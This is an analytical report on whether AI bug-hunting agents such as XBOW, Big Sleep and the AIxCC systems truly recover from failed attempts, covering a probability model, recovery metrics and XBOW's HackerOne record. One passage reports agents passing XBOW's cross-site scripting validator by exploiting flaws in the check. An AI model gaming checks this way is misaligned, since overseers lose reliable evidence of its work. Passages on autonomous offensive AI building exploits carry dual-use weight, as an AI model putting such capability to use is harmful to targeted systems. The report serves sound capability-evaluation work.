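# Do AI Vulnerability-Finding Systems in Real Use Show Better Recovery from Failed Attempts? The Evidence from 2024 to 2026

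## Recovery from failed attempts and the systems that may show it

Some software mistakes let an outsider crash a program, read private data or take control of a machine. Security researchers have long searched for these flaws by hand and with automatic tools. Since 2024 they have also used AI agents, which have found real flaws in a database engine that had already been through years of automatic testing, in the live websites of large companies, and in open-source projects that a US defence agency picked for a competition. Finding a flaw usually takes many failed attempts, so agents may have found these because they have become better at recovering from failure, or for some other reason, such as making many more attempts.

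An agent is a language model that works in a loop: it calls a tool, reads the output and chooses its next step. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory, scheduling and automatic checks. A run is one agent's work on one target, from a fresh start until the agent succeeds, gives up or is stopped. Each run can leave a transcript, a step-by-step record of the model's text, its tool calls and their results. Transcripts are important here because a list of finished discoveries doesn't show what happened after each failure.

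### What counts as recovery

To recover, an agent has to notice that a step has failed, find out why, and change course so that the run can still succeed. Google Project Zero, the company's team of flaw hunters, describes a small example from Google's Big Sleep agent. The agent ran a test on a database program, and the test stopped with an error because it needed a software module that this copy of the program lacked. In its next message, the agent identified the missing module as the cause. It then looked for a component that the program did contain and wrote a new test around it. Rerunning the old test would have shown only persistence, which means continuing to try whether or not the agent learns from earlier attempts.

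Repeating a failed action is sometimes correct, though. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) points out that the right response depends on the error. If a connection drops or a service temporarily refuses further requests, the agent should make the same call again, provided that repeating it is safe. Repeating the call will not fix a missing module. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), which classifies agent failures, calls it a "step loop" when an agent repeats earlier steps without justification.

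Outside security, researchers have started to count recoveries directly. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 transcripts of agents doing office and web tasks and marked 1,403 errors. Their definition of recovery is looser than the one above, because it includes any error the agent later resolves without outside help, even if it never visibly diagnoses the problem. Agents recovered from 725 of the errors, including 172 for which annotators could not find a point where the agent recognized the error. The median recovery took two steps on one set of tasks and three on the other.

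The same study compared three models on tasks where all of them made errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64.4% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 43.8%. This is the kind of evidence needed to answer the question, but the two models made different errors, so part of the gap may come from the newer model's errors being easier to undo. Partial recovery also did little to help agents complete tasks. They completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error in the run, 18.0% when they recovered from only some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none.

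### Four ways past the same failure

A run that ends in success after a failure may contain no recovery at all. The missing module can serve again to show why.

If the agent reads the error message and writes a different test, it recovers within the run, since information from the failure shapes the next attempt. The harness can contribute to this recovery. In a trace from *ReflexGrad* (2025), an agent in a simulated household tried and failed to heat a tomato on the stove. Software that scored its progress then triggered a separate diagnosis, which found that the simulation allows heating only in a microwave, and the agent went to the microwave. The harness contributed as much to this recovery as the model did.

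In a restart, by contrast, the harness abandons the run and begins another with no memory of it, and the new run may happen to choose a test that does not need the module. With enough restarts, a success becomes likely even if no single run can recover from a failure. Running models over the same code several times is normal practice. TelecomTalk's *Google AI Finds Sandbox Escape Bug in Chrome's Codebase* lists it among the design principles of a Google agent that checks the Chrome browser.

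Sometimes the harness, the program that runs the tests, fails. If it crashes, supervising software can restart it, perhaps without informing the model. This kind of repair was vital in DARPA's competition. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on automatic patching, explains that teams could not touch their systems after deploying them, so any failure could halt a whole system. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, report that one finalist's system stopped working after its central scheduler ran out of memory. Surviving such a crash shows good engineering, but it is not evidence that a language model can recover from a failed line of attack.

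Finally, a person may step in, for example by installing a missing module or telling the agent to try something else, so that the run can continue. Another program can also do this. *Sentry* (2026) describes software that intervenes when an agent is stuck, gives it a corrected next step and then checks whether the help worked. The paper sensibly counts a failure as resolved if the agent stops the faulty behaviour and makes valid progress again, and as unresolved if the same pattern persists. But even when the failure is resolved, the diagnosis came from outside the agent, and a polished account of the discovery could easily omit this.

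### Some security vocabulary

A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers do not know about when someone finds it, so no fix exists yet. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* contrasts it with an n-day, a flaw that the maintainers have fixed but that remains on every machine without the update. Researchers usually show that a flaw is real with a proof of vulnerability (PoV), an input that triggers the flaw and, for example, crashes the program.

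Fuzzing is an older automatic way of finding such inputs. A fuzzer feeds a program many varied inputs and checks for crashes. The method works well on many kinds of program, but it is not foolproof, as TechRadar's *One of Google's "big AI" projects uncovered some serious security threats* notes. A fuzzer also needs a small program, called a fuzzing harness, to pass the inputs to the code under test. This is unrelated to the harness around an agent.

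Many companies run a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws in their products. The company must then triage the reports, deciding whether each one describes something real, new and worth fixing. Triage takes skilled people's time, so a flood of wrong reports does harm even when some good ones are among them.

### The three systems

XBOW is both a start-up and its product, an agent that tests web applications. TechSpot put the company's first-year funding at more than $117 million. According to XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*, the engineers tested the agent first on practice exercises, then on open-source programs whose source code it could read, and then on the live sites of companies with programmes on HackerOne, a large bug-bounty platform, where it had no inside knowledge. The agent reports flaws, and each finding first goes through a validator, an automatic check that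 the flaw is real. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of XBOW, in NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, argues for checks that do not depend on a language model's judgment. XBOW describes the system as fully autonomous, though its security staff reviewed the reports before submission to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools. HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins explained in The Star's *One of the best hackers in the US is an AI bot* (2025) that the platform's reputation ranking, which made XBOW famous, reflects how many flaws a participant has found and how important each one is.

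Google DeepMind and Google Project Zero developed Big Sleep, according to Google's *A summer of security*. It grew out of their earlier project, Naptime. The agent works on source code and has tools for browsing the code and running the program under a debugger. In its first large trial, the team gave it recent changes to SQLite, a widely used open-source database engine, and asked it to look for related problems that the changes had left unfixed. The team considered this concrete starting point a better fit for the models of the time than an open-ended search. A successful run ends with an input that crashes the program and a written explanation of the cause. In 2024, Google Project Zero thought that a fuzzer written for the specific target would probably find flaws at least as well.

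The third case is the set of rival systems built for the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health. Each competitor had to build a cyber reasoning system (CRS) that finds and patches flaws automatically, and the rules strictly prohibited human interaction, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the runner-up. DARPA had run a similar contest from 2014 to 2016, but *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, notes that the earlier systems worked on simplified programs in a controlled testbed, whereas the new ones had to handle real open-source software. The organisers planted most of the flaws in that software. A CRS could submit proofs of vulnerability (PoVs), patches, verdicts on warnings from other analysis tools, and bundles linking these submissions.

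These systems are much larger than a single agent. Zhang and colleagues describe how Team Atlanta's entry combined several independent bug-finding modules with eight patching agents, while Trail of Bits used language models only where traditional tools fell short. All seven finalists ran fuzzers in parallel. When such a system eventually succeeds, it may be hard to tell which part was responsible.

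### Milestones from 2024 to late 2026

Any list of this kind is incomplete. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), on a study by Google's threat-intelligence group, reports that public data undercount the flaws AI finds because CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws, has no standard tag for them and because cloud providers often fix flaws without requesting an entry.

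- August 2024: AIxCC holds its semifinal at the DEF CON security conference, and seven of 42 teams advance.
- October 2024: Big Sleep's developers report an exploitable flaw in SQLite, and the maintainers fix it the same day. The public announcement follows in the autumn.
- 24 June 2025: XBOW announces that its agent ranks first on HackerOne's US leaderboard.
- July 2025: Google Cloud describes how Big Sleep, with help from threat intelligence, identified a SQLite flaw that attackers were about to use. Deccan Herald's *Google's AI agent Big Sleep detects first major cybersecurity vulnerability* (2025) carries the news on 16 July.
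- 8 August 2025: DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) names Team Atlanta as the winner, ahead of Trail of Bits and Theori. Four of the seven finalist systems become open source that day.
- 18 August 2025: Waisman (2025), in *XBOW on HackerOne*, reports that the agent has topped the worldwide ranking for the second quarter, and that the company will now concentrate on its customers.
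- April 2026: Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview finds a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD, according to Ganglani (2026), in *AI Pentesting Agents*, a post on a personal blog.
- 11 May 2026: Rowe (2026), in *Google Reports a First*, covers Google's discovery of a zero-day exploit that criminals had apparently built with AI. ITPro's *Google says AI is now being used to build zero-days* adds that the attackers had planned to use it on a mass scale.
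- 1 October 2026: Help Net Security reports that attackers exploited a flaw within four days of its public disclosure. An AI research agent, Hacktron, had discovered it.
- 16 November 2026: Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports on an attackers' system that works with no human in the loop.

### Why assessors of dangerous capabilities care

Laboratories and government institutes that test AI models for dangerous capabilities care about recovery because breaking into a real network takes many steps, and plenty of them fail. A password does not work, a tool is missing, or a server runs a different version from the one the attacker expected. An agent that cannot get past such failures needs help from a skilled person, and skilled people are scarce. If agents can manage alone, people without the skill could attempt long operations, and one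 operator could run many at once. The system that Google described in November 2026 makes this concern less hypothetical. Hindustan Times reports that the system ran round the clock, worked out from published fixes what each had repaired, and attacked sites without waiting for anyone's approval. But a system can run unattended without being able to recover from failures. A program that sends the same attack to a great many sites will get into some that have not updated, and it can ignore its failures on the rest.

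## Why counts of discovered bugs do not measure recovery

Companies that build bug-finding agents usually report how many flaws their agents have found. That number goes up when agents recover better from failure, but also when they make fewer mistakes, run more often, or search more software. A higher count alone doesn't show which of these changed.

### An illustration with 30 steps

Suppose that a run has n steps and that the agent must get through all of them to find a flaw. Each step fails with probability f. After a failure the agent recovers with probability r and carries on; otherwise the run is over. A step therefore ends the run with probability f(1 − r). If the steps are independent of one another, the run succeeds with probability

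(1 − f(1 − r))ⁿ

In this illustration, the numbers are invented and each run has n = 30 steps. An agent that fails at one step in ten and never recovers (f = 0.1, r = 0) succeeds in 0.9³⁰ of its runs, or about 4%. If it recovered from half of its failures, it would succeed in 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, a fivefold gain from recovery alone. But an agent that never recovers and fails at only one step in twenty also succeeds in about 21% of its runs, because f(1 − r) is 0.05 in both cases. The first agent, without any improvement, would also succeed on about 21% of targets if its operator gave it five or six fresh runs at each one.

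| Chance that a step fails (f) | Chance of recovery (r) | Runs per target | Targets with a success | Recoveries per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 4% | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 1 | 21% | 1.6 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 21% | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.75 | 1 | 21% | 4.7 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 5 or 6 | 19% or 23% | 0 |

If we know only that an agent found flaws in 21 of 100 targets, it could match any of the last four rows. A count of 21 flaws, without the number of runs or targets attempted, could also match the first row, because an agent that succeeds in 4% of runs finds about 21 flaws if it makes one run at each of 500 targets.

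An agent that relies on restarts needs more attempts as runs get longer. At 100 steps, the agent with f = 0.1 and no recovery succeeds about once in 38,000 runs. If a developer reports a 100-step success after a few dozen runs, restarts alone are a poor explanation, but a lower error rate is still a good one.

### What successful transcripts leave out

Published transcripts are also a poor measure of recovery, because developers tend to publish the runs that worked. Google Project Zero, for instance, says its Big Sleep excerpts come from a "successful run". In the 30-step model, a failure without a recovery ends the run, so the agent must have recovered from every failure in a successful run. Transcripts of successful runs would therefore show a recovery rate of 100% whether r is 0.9 or 0.01.

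The number of recoveries per successful run doesn't reliably measure skill at recovering either. In the table, the agent with 4.7 recoveries per successful run succeeds no more often than the agent with 1.6. A higher number may only mean that the agent makes more mistakes. If r stays at 0.5 and f doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, the number of recoveries per successful run rises from 1.6 to 3.3, while the success rate falls from 21% to 4%.

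Failed runs understate recovery. With f = 0.1 and r = 0.5, the agent recovers from only about 36% of the failures in its failed runs, because each of those runs ends with an unrecovered failure. Only counting successful and failed runs together gives the true rate of 50%. Agents showed a similar split in the office and web tasks that Duan and colleagues examined, recovering on average from 71.9% of the errors in a successful run and 37.8% of those in an unsuccessful one.

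In an extreme case, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. The method almost guarantees this result, because the annotator recorded the earliest fault in each run whose consequences reached the final failure, and a fault that the agents had fully corrected would not qualify. The study is more useful for finding out where recovery fails. In 72% of the runs, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it.

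### Restarts in practice

Google researchers Glazunov and Brand (2024) recommended restarts in June 2024 when they described Project Naptime, the forerunner of Big Sleep. They had hoped a language model would consider several theories about a flaw within one run, but this proved very inefficient. They advised developers to start several independent runs instead, each following its own theory, and to use an automatic check to identify the successes. They considered this a deliberate way to explore that did not need a large number of runs.

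Naptime was tested on small artificial programs from a Meta benchmark. In the corrected version of the harder test, in which the agent had to make a program crash, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 with one run per program, 0.51 with ten and 0.55 with twenty. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.22, 0.51 and 0.58. GPT-4 Turbo was ahead with one run and Gemini slightly ahead with twenty, although only the number of attempts had changed.

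The same test also allows a rough comparison between restarts and a loop in which recovery is possible. Glazunov and Brand asked GPT-4 Turbo to name an input that would crash the program. It had to answer at once, without tools or a chance to test the input. Ten such guesses per program scored 0.32, the same as one run of the agent, which had tools and could see its failures and respond to them. Twenty guesses also scored 0.32, while the agent's score kept rising with more runs. Part of the agent's advantage may come from recovery, but it also had a debugger, a way to run calculations and room to reason before answering.

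Repeated runs helped the agent less than the 30-step model predicts. If GPT-4 Turbo had a 32% chance of solving every program, ten runs would have solved about 98% of them, but they solved only 51%. Some programs were evidently much harder for it than others, and extra attempts helped little on those. On the original version of the test, doubling the limit from 16 steps to 32 also raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score after twenty runs from 0.60 to 0.76. Extra steps give an agent more time to recover, but also more time to make lucky guesses.

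These language models are long out of date, but people still run agents many times, for example in Anthropic's scanning campaigns. The purest published case of repeated runs involves no agent. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) tests whether OpenAI's o3 could find a flaw in the Linux kernel's file-sharing server that Heelan had already found by hand. He gave it about 3,300 lines of relevant code, told it what class of flaw to look for, and asked the same question 100 times. The model had no tools, so it could not test an idea and try another if the first failed. It may have dropped some wrong ideas while reasoning, but not in response to any outside result.

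o3 found the known flaw in 8 of the 100 runs. It concluded that there was no bug in 66, and Heelan counts another 28 reports as false. (The figures add up to 102, perhaps because some runs produced more than one report.) Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none. Heelan reads this as a two- to threefold improvement of o3 over Sonnet 3.7, although with so few successes the difference could be chance. If these rates are right, o3 is almost certain to find the flaw at least once in 100 runs and Sonnet 3.7 has about a 95% chance, so a list of the flaws each model discovered would probably show no difference between them.

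Heelan then made the task harder by supplying about 12,000 lines of code. The model found the known flaw in only 1 of 100 runs, but in the output of the others, he found a report of a similar flaw elsewhere in the server, which he had not known about. This was a real zero-day in very widely used software, and it came from restarts plus a person who knew the code well enough to recognise a correct report. Heelan doesn't state how many runs reported the new flaw, but he puts the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50. In reply to a reader, he compared the method to fuzzing and argued that even 99% nonsense is tolerable if the user can filter it out.

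### Trying to infer recovery from success rates

Success rates are more informative than counts of discoveries because they take into account the number of attempts. Researchers have used them to study recovery, with mixed results. The research organisation METR tests agents on tasks of different lengths, measured by the time a person needs to complete them. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failing per minute of human work explained METR's results well. Under this rule, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of the two-hour ones. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all go right, and as a hint that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

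This is weak evidence about recovery. In the 30-step model, for any given r, the chance of a fatal failure is the same at every step. An agent that recovers from nine out of ten mistakes can therefore have the same curve as one that never recovers but makes a tenth as many mistakes.

In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate, after a new analysis by Gus Hamilton found that the rate appeared to fall as tasks went on for every AI model in the data. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce this pattern even if agents do not correct themselves once they are under way. Suppose that an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour on half of its tasks and a 50% chance on the other half. It completes 70% of the one-hour tasks. If it had a 70% chance of getting through each hour on every task, it would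 complete 24% of the four-hour tasks. Instead it completes 36%, nearly all of them from the easy half. The failure rate seems to fall even though it is constant within each task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

Zhao (2026) shows formally, in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, that a curve like METR's cannot establish that the failure rate falls within a task. Repeated runs of the same task help somewhat because they show how much tasks differ in difficulty. If two runs of the same task nearly always end the same way, difficulty must vary a lot between tasks. Using METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no evidence that failure becomes less likely as a task goes on. For five leading models in METR's earlier data release, the results suggested that it becomes more likely. These conclusions rest on assumptions that the data cannot verify, including that a long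 task behaves like a shorter one continued. Zhao suggests running the same task at several lengths and deliberately inserting errors to separate recovery from task difficulty.

### Where the 30-step model is too simple

In real runs, a step's chance of success depends on what happened in earlier steps. Wang and colleagues cite figures for SWE-agent, a coding agent, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The first failure may have made the agent's next attempts worse, or the difficult edits may have failed more than once. When agents in the study by Duan and colleagues had recovered from one error, they went on to recover from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, against 47.5% of later errors of other types. A single value of r for the whole run does not show this difference.

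Dependence between steps can also affect how success changes with task length. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a study of 23,392 runs by ten AI models, reports that average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 59.8% on medium ones. For most of the models, the drop was steeper than independent steps would predict. The paper attributes this to agents persisting in their errors. That may be right, but steadily accumulating errors would not explain why average success then levelled off, at 50.5% on long tasks and 52.1% on very long ones.

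Some failures are also harmless. In some of the successful runs that Duan and colleagues studied, the agent recovered from none of its errors, which is why the recovery rate in successful runs was 71.9% rather than the 100% in the 30-step model. A published success can contain an uncorrected mistake, so the bias in published transcripts is strong but not absolute.

Finally, an agent may carry an error for a long time before correcting it. Duan and colleagues recorded one recovery that took 78 steps. Wang and colleagues use a second illustrative model to allow for this delay. At each step, a run without an error has a 3% chance of picking one up, and an existing error has a 5% chance of ending the run. If the agent never corrects errors, about 10% of runs survive for 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of correcting an existing error at each step, about 60% do. Recovery can therefore matter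 a great deal in long runs, but each such refinement to the model adds another unknown, which makes it even harder to infer the recovery rate from the number of successes.

### The data that would measure recovery

To estimate r, researchers need all the runs, including those that found nothing, with a record of each failure and what the agent did next. Under the 30-step model, they can instead use the success rate over all runs, which gives f(1 − r), and the average number of recoveries in successful runs, which then gives f × r. Together, these determine f and r. For example, a 21% success rate and 1.6 recoveries per success give f = 0.1 and r = 0.5. But this method requires the total number of runs and a representative sample of the successes, which a list of discoveries doesn't provide, and it fails if the steps depend on one another.

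Measuring the two quantities directly is more reliable. *GTAGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents play a video game, reports how often agents make a first error of each kind across 150 tasks and, separately, how often they recover within the next ten decisions, which they did in 179 of 565 cases (31.7%). The recovery rate depends on the time limit. *SciAgentGym* (2026), which tests agents on scientific tools, counts a recovery only if the very next action is correct, while Duan and colleagues accept one at any later point in the run, so the same transcript could have three different recovery rates. An agent whose run stops early might also have recovered with more time, so *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, uses "unrecoverable" only to mean that nobody observed a recovery.

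The results must also include success rates, not just a ranking. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a benchmark's record of which recovery action works best cannot distinguish two actions that succeed 90% and 80% of the time from two that succeed 20% and 10% of the time.

A comparison between agents also needs the same targets. Across all the computer-use tasks in the study by Duan and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5's recovery rate was 5.0 percentage points higher than that of Kimi K2.5, a model from another developer. When the comparison was limited to the same tasks, those where all three models being compared made errors, the gap was 11.7 points. The harness and the amount of human help must also stay fixed, because changing either could raise r without any change in the language model.

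Complete records of this kind are rare, but reading a random sample of failed runs is an easier start. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compared 31 failed runs by an older GPT-4 model with 32 by a newer model. The newer model adapted to mistakes markedly better, while the older one tended to repeat actions that had not worked. Selective publication of successes cannot explain this difference, because the runs were drawn at random from the failures. However, the newer model probably failed on harder tasks, and a few dozen transcripts are too few to estimate r reliably.

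## XBOW's bug-bounty record on HackerOne

XBOW ranked first on HackerOne's US leaderboard in June 2025, and its record is better documented than most claims about bug-finding agents. XBOW published how companies had responded to nearly all of the roughly 1,060 reports it had sent them, including those they turned down. These figures show how often companies accepted a finished report, but not how many runs the agent needed to produce one.

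### From programme rules to a submitted report

HackerOne hosts hundreds of thousands of potential targets, more than a start-up could afford to test, so XBOW's engineers built software to choose among them. They first had to establish what each company allowed. Because companies often write their rules for human readers, XBOW used language models and some manual work to extract the permitted web addresses. Even so, one programme that did not allow automatic scanners removed XBOW.

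The software then scored each site on signals such as its appearance, the technology behind it, the number of functions an outsider could reach, and whether it had a login form or a firewall. Large companies often run many near-identical copies of a site, and a flaw in one copy is likely to exist in the others. XBOW compared the text and screenshots of sites to group these copies, so that the agent would work on different targets.

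In CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, founder Oege de Moor explains that staff next gave the agent a site's address, and sometimes extra information such as login details, and that the agent then worked alone until it reported its findings. It had a time budget for certain tasks. De Moor saw a task that took more than 100 attempts as a sign that engineers needed to adjust the system.

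Each claimed flaw went to a validator. For cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run a script in another visitor's browser, the validator opened the site in an automated browser and checked that the script ran. Other flaws are harder to confirm from outside. Dolan-Gavitt (2025), in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, recommends hiding a string where no attacker should be able to read it and checking whether the agent can produce it. But hiding a string on a company's server requires the company's cooperation, which a bug hunter usually doesn't have. For some of the most serious flaws, such as those that let an attacker run commands on the server, XBOW had to use rougher checks that produced more false alarms.

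The last step was the staff review. HackerOne had required this since February 2025, when Prins announced in *Welcome, Hackbots* that people must investigate and confirm an AI system's findings before anyone submits them. The rule was still in HackerOne's *Code of Conduct* in November 2026. By De Moor's own account, then, people are involved at the start and end of the process, and engineers are also involved in between when a task takes too many attempts. XBOW does not say how many findings its staff held back, so the published reports may be only a selection of what the system found.

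### How the ranking awards points

HackerOne's country ranking adds up participants' reputation points, according to HackerOne's *Announcing New Leaderboards*. Participants choose whether to appear in it. Under the rules in an early 2026 version of HackerOne's *Reputation*, a report earns seven points when the company accepts it, and another 10 to 50 if the company also pays a bounty, depending on how the payment compares with the programme's average. If the company closes a report as "informative", meaning that it needs no action, the sender's points don't change. The sender loses five points for a report closed as "not applicable", but can avoid this by withdrawing it first. The rules may have been slightly different in June 2025, and reports to unpaid programmes may have counted differently.

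Under this system, a participant can reach the top with a few reports that earn large bounty bonuses or with many that earn no bounty. Ten reports that each earn the largest bonus are worth 570 points, and 82 accepted reports without a bounty are worth 574. HackerOne deducts nothing for the computing time or failed attempts behind a report. HackerOne's *Expanding Reputation* conceded that the points sometimes favoured quantity over quality and introduced two averages to correct for this. HackerOne's *Signal & Impact* defines Signal as the average reputation per report and Impact as the average reputation per bounty. However, Signal ignores reports marked as duplicate, informative or withdrawn, so a participant can submit many of these and still look accurate.

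XBOW focused on submitting many reports. Prins told CyberScoop that the agent resembled hunters who earn their living from many small bugs. The article gives its score as about 17. This is presumably its Impact score, which can reach 50, rather than its reputation, since new accounts start with 100 reputation points. Amélie Koran, a security practitioner, called the categories on XBOW's profile "surface material". De Moor disputed this and promised examples of more complex finds.

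Commenters on Hacker News made a similar criticism in the thread *XBOW, an autonomous penetration tester, has reached the top spot on HackerOne*. One called HackerOne an "economic numbers game" because most of its programmes pay little and do not attract the best researchers, but still considered the result important because the world has many easy bugs and too few people willing to look for them. *Milestone announcements by young AI applications startups* (2026), a post by a former security researcher building a company in the same field, adds that XBOW had earned less than $40,000 in bounties since opening its account in February 2024. It also repeats a colleague's estimate that 90% of XBOW's score came from cross-site scripting. The estimate is second-hand and comes from a competitor, but it is consistent with XBOW's validators working best on that kind of flaw.

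HackerOne changed the ranking soon afterwards. According to its *Hacking in the Age of AI*, the ranking now separates individual researchers from companies and AI-powered groups.

### What companies did with the reports

| Outcome by late June 2025 | Reports | Share of decided reports |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved: the company fixed the flaw | 130 | 15% |
| Triaged: the company accepted the report but had not fixed the flaw | 303 | 34% |
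| Duplicate: the company already had a report of it | 208 | 23% |
| Informative | 209 | 24% |
| Not applicable | 36 | 4% |
| New or pending | 158 | – |

The outcomes add up to 1,044, slightly fewer than the 1,060 reports XBOW says it submitted. Companies had decided on 886 of them and accepted 433, or 49%. If every duplicate was also a real flaw, the agent was right in 641 cases, or 72%. That assumption is a little generous, because a report can duplicate one that the company rejected, and HackerOne has a penalty for this.

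In the same post, XBOW claimed that programme owners had confirmed every submission as a real, actionable security issue. Its own figures contradict this, since companies had closed 245 reports as informative or not applicable and had not yet decided on another 158. De Moor made a more modest claim to CyberScoop, that every bug reported to HackerOne had been validated, and put the false-positive rate between 0 and 10% depending on the type of flaw. That rate is compatible with the number of closed reports if most of the informative ones described something real that the company did not care about. XBOW says that many of these came from programmes whose rules exclude certain kinds of flaw, or flaws in other companies' software. It also says that its own staff withdrew most of the 36 "not applicable" reports, which suggests that some mistakes got past both the validators and the first review.

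Whether XBOW's reports were accepted depended heavily on which company judged them. A Hacker News commenter found that Walt Disney had accepted 22 of 24 closed reports and AT&T 3 of 43. Others replied that AT&T excludes far more kinds of report and that some companies never mark a report invalid. A change in XBOW's overall acceptance rate could therefore come from a different mix of companies, with no change in the agent.

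A severity rating evidently did not mean that the company had accepted the report. XBOW reports that over the previous 90 days, programme owners had rated 54 of its submissions critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. These add up to 885, more than all the accepted, duplicate and undecided reports together. Even if the 16 reports missing from the outcome figures are included, companies must have closed at least 70 of the rated reports as informative or not applicable.

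In *Welcome, Hackbots*, Prins quotes XBOW as having submitted 65 reports since September 2024, 20 of them critical, which put it 11th in the US after about three months. In the 90 days before the June announcement, it submitted at least 885, but only 6% were critical, down from 31%. A sharp rise in volume with a lower share of critical flaws looks more like a wider search for common bugs, and XBOW had built software for that purpose. The agent may also have become better at recovering from failed attempts.

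### Repeated attempts and chosen targets

XBOW's figures cover only what happened after the agent finished its work. They omit how many runs there were, how many failed and how long they lasted, so they cannot be used to calculate a recovery rate.

There is good evidence that repeated attempts were part of XBOW's method. In Sequoia Capital's *XBOW CEO and GitHub Copilot Creator Oege de Moor*, an interview from before the company topped the ranking, de Moor said that because language models are unpredictable, "you just have to run it many times". Dolan-Gavitt reports that in a separate project on open-source web applications, XBOW attacked each program 100 times for each of three or four classes of flaw. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (2025), Black Hat's summary of Dolan-Gavitt's talk, notes that validators let an agent make any number of attempts without giving human reviewers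 more to read.

An agent that never recovers from a failed attempt and succeeds in only 4% of its runs would find the flaw in about 98% of targets if it made 100 independent runs at each one and all the targets were equally hard.

XBOW probably could not make a hundred attempts on a live site. De Moor told Sequoia Capital that a customer's site would shut the agent out if it tried, whereas XBOW could attack open-source software on its own servers as often as it liked. The 100-attempt mark he later gave CyberScoop may not describe the HackerOne work, and he did not define an attempt. It could be a fresh run or another try within the same run, and the agent could recover from a failure only in the second case. He also said that better language models need fewer attempts to find a flaw. They could do this by making fewer mistakes or by recovering better from them.

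Target selection also raises the count. XBOW's scoring system was meant to find the sites with the highest return on investment. If it worked, the agent tested more sites with easy flaws than it would have in a random sample, and each run needed less recovery from failed attempts to succeed. XBOW did not publish how many sites the agent tested without finding anything, so the 1,060 reports could represent a high success rate on a few thousand sites or a very low one on many more of the hundreds of thousands available.

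The kind of flaw matters too. Casey Ellis, founder of the rival platform Bugcrowd, told CyberScoop that the flaws such agents find vary in impact but are relatively easy to test for and to confirm with software. He added that language models do well when they have firm instructions and clear feedback. Recovery should also be easiest under these conditions, because a failed attempt quickly produces a visible result that the agent can use. Even if XBOW's agent recovered often from failed attempts at cross-site scripting, it might do much worse on a flaw in a company's refund process, where nothing on the screen shows that an attempt has failed.

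A validator checks only the result. It would pass a flaw whether the agent found it on the first try, after working past several failures, or by luck on the fortieth run. Dolan-Gavitt also describes three ways an agent passed the cross-site scripting check without finding a real flaw, by exploiting mistakes in the check. In a transcript, this could look much like recovery, since the agent fails, changes its approach and then passes. These cases, which XBOW's staff evidently noticed, show why a passed check alone is weak evidence of successful recovery.

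### What the record has in its favour

The HackerOne campaign was still a harder test than most. Unlike in XBOW's open-source work, the agent had no source code, and the sites ranged from new technology to 30-year-old systems. Human hunters were searching the same programmes, as shown by the 208 duplicates. Outside companies with no reason to favour XBOW judged the reports and accepted 433. The agent found a previously unknown flaw in a Palo Alto Networks remote-access product, which affected more than 2,000 machines. Even commenters who were sceptical of AI in security praised the company's technical work. Dolan-Gavitt, posting in the Hacker News thread as moyix, stressed that every report came with a working demonstration of the flaw.

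The agent also very likely recovered from some failures while testing so many unfamiliar sites, since web addresses lead nowhere, logins expire and firewalls block requests. De Moor gave Sequoia Capital an example from a financial institution that was working with XBOW. The agent tried a trick that had worked on another part of the site, found that it lacked a piece of information, searched the site's code for candidates and tried them until one worked. This fits the definition of recovery well, but it is a founder's summary of one impressive success, and it comes from a customer's site rather than from HackerOne. It shows that the version of XBOW's agent from around late 2024 could recover, but not how often it did.

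XBOW may be able to answer that question itself. It says it collected traces during the campaign to improve its models, so it presumably has step-by-step records of many runs.

### After the leaderboard

In August 2025, XBOW shifted its focus from the HackerOne ranking to helping customers test software before release. Waisman, its head of security, wrote that the campaign had answered the company's question of whether an autonomous system could match a human hacker. XBOW would keep using HackerOne to test its most experimental capabilities. Finances were another reason to shift, since de Moor had told CyberScoop that the bounties brought in less than the agent cost to run.

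This makes later rankings hard to compare with June's. Waisman also says XBOW released each new capability on HackerOne as soon as the team developed it, so the harness kept changing even during the campaign.

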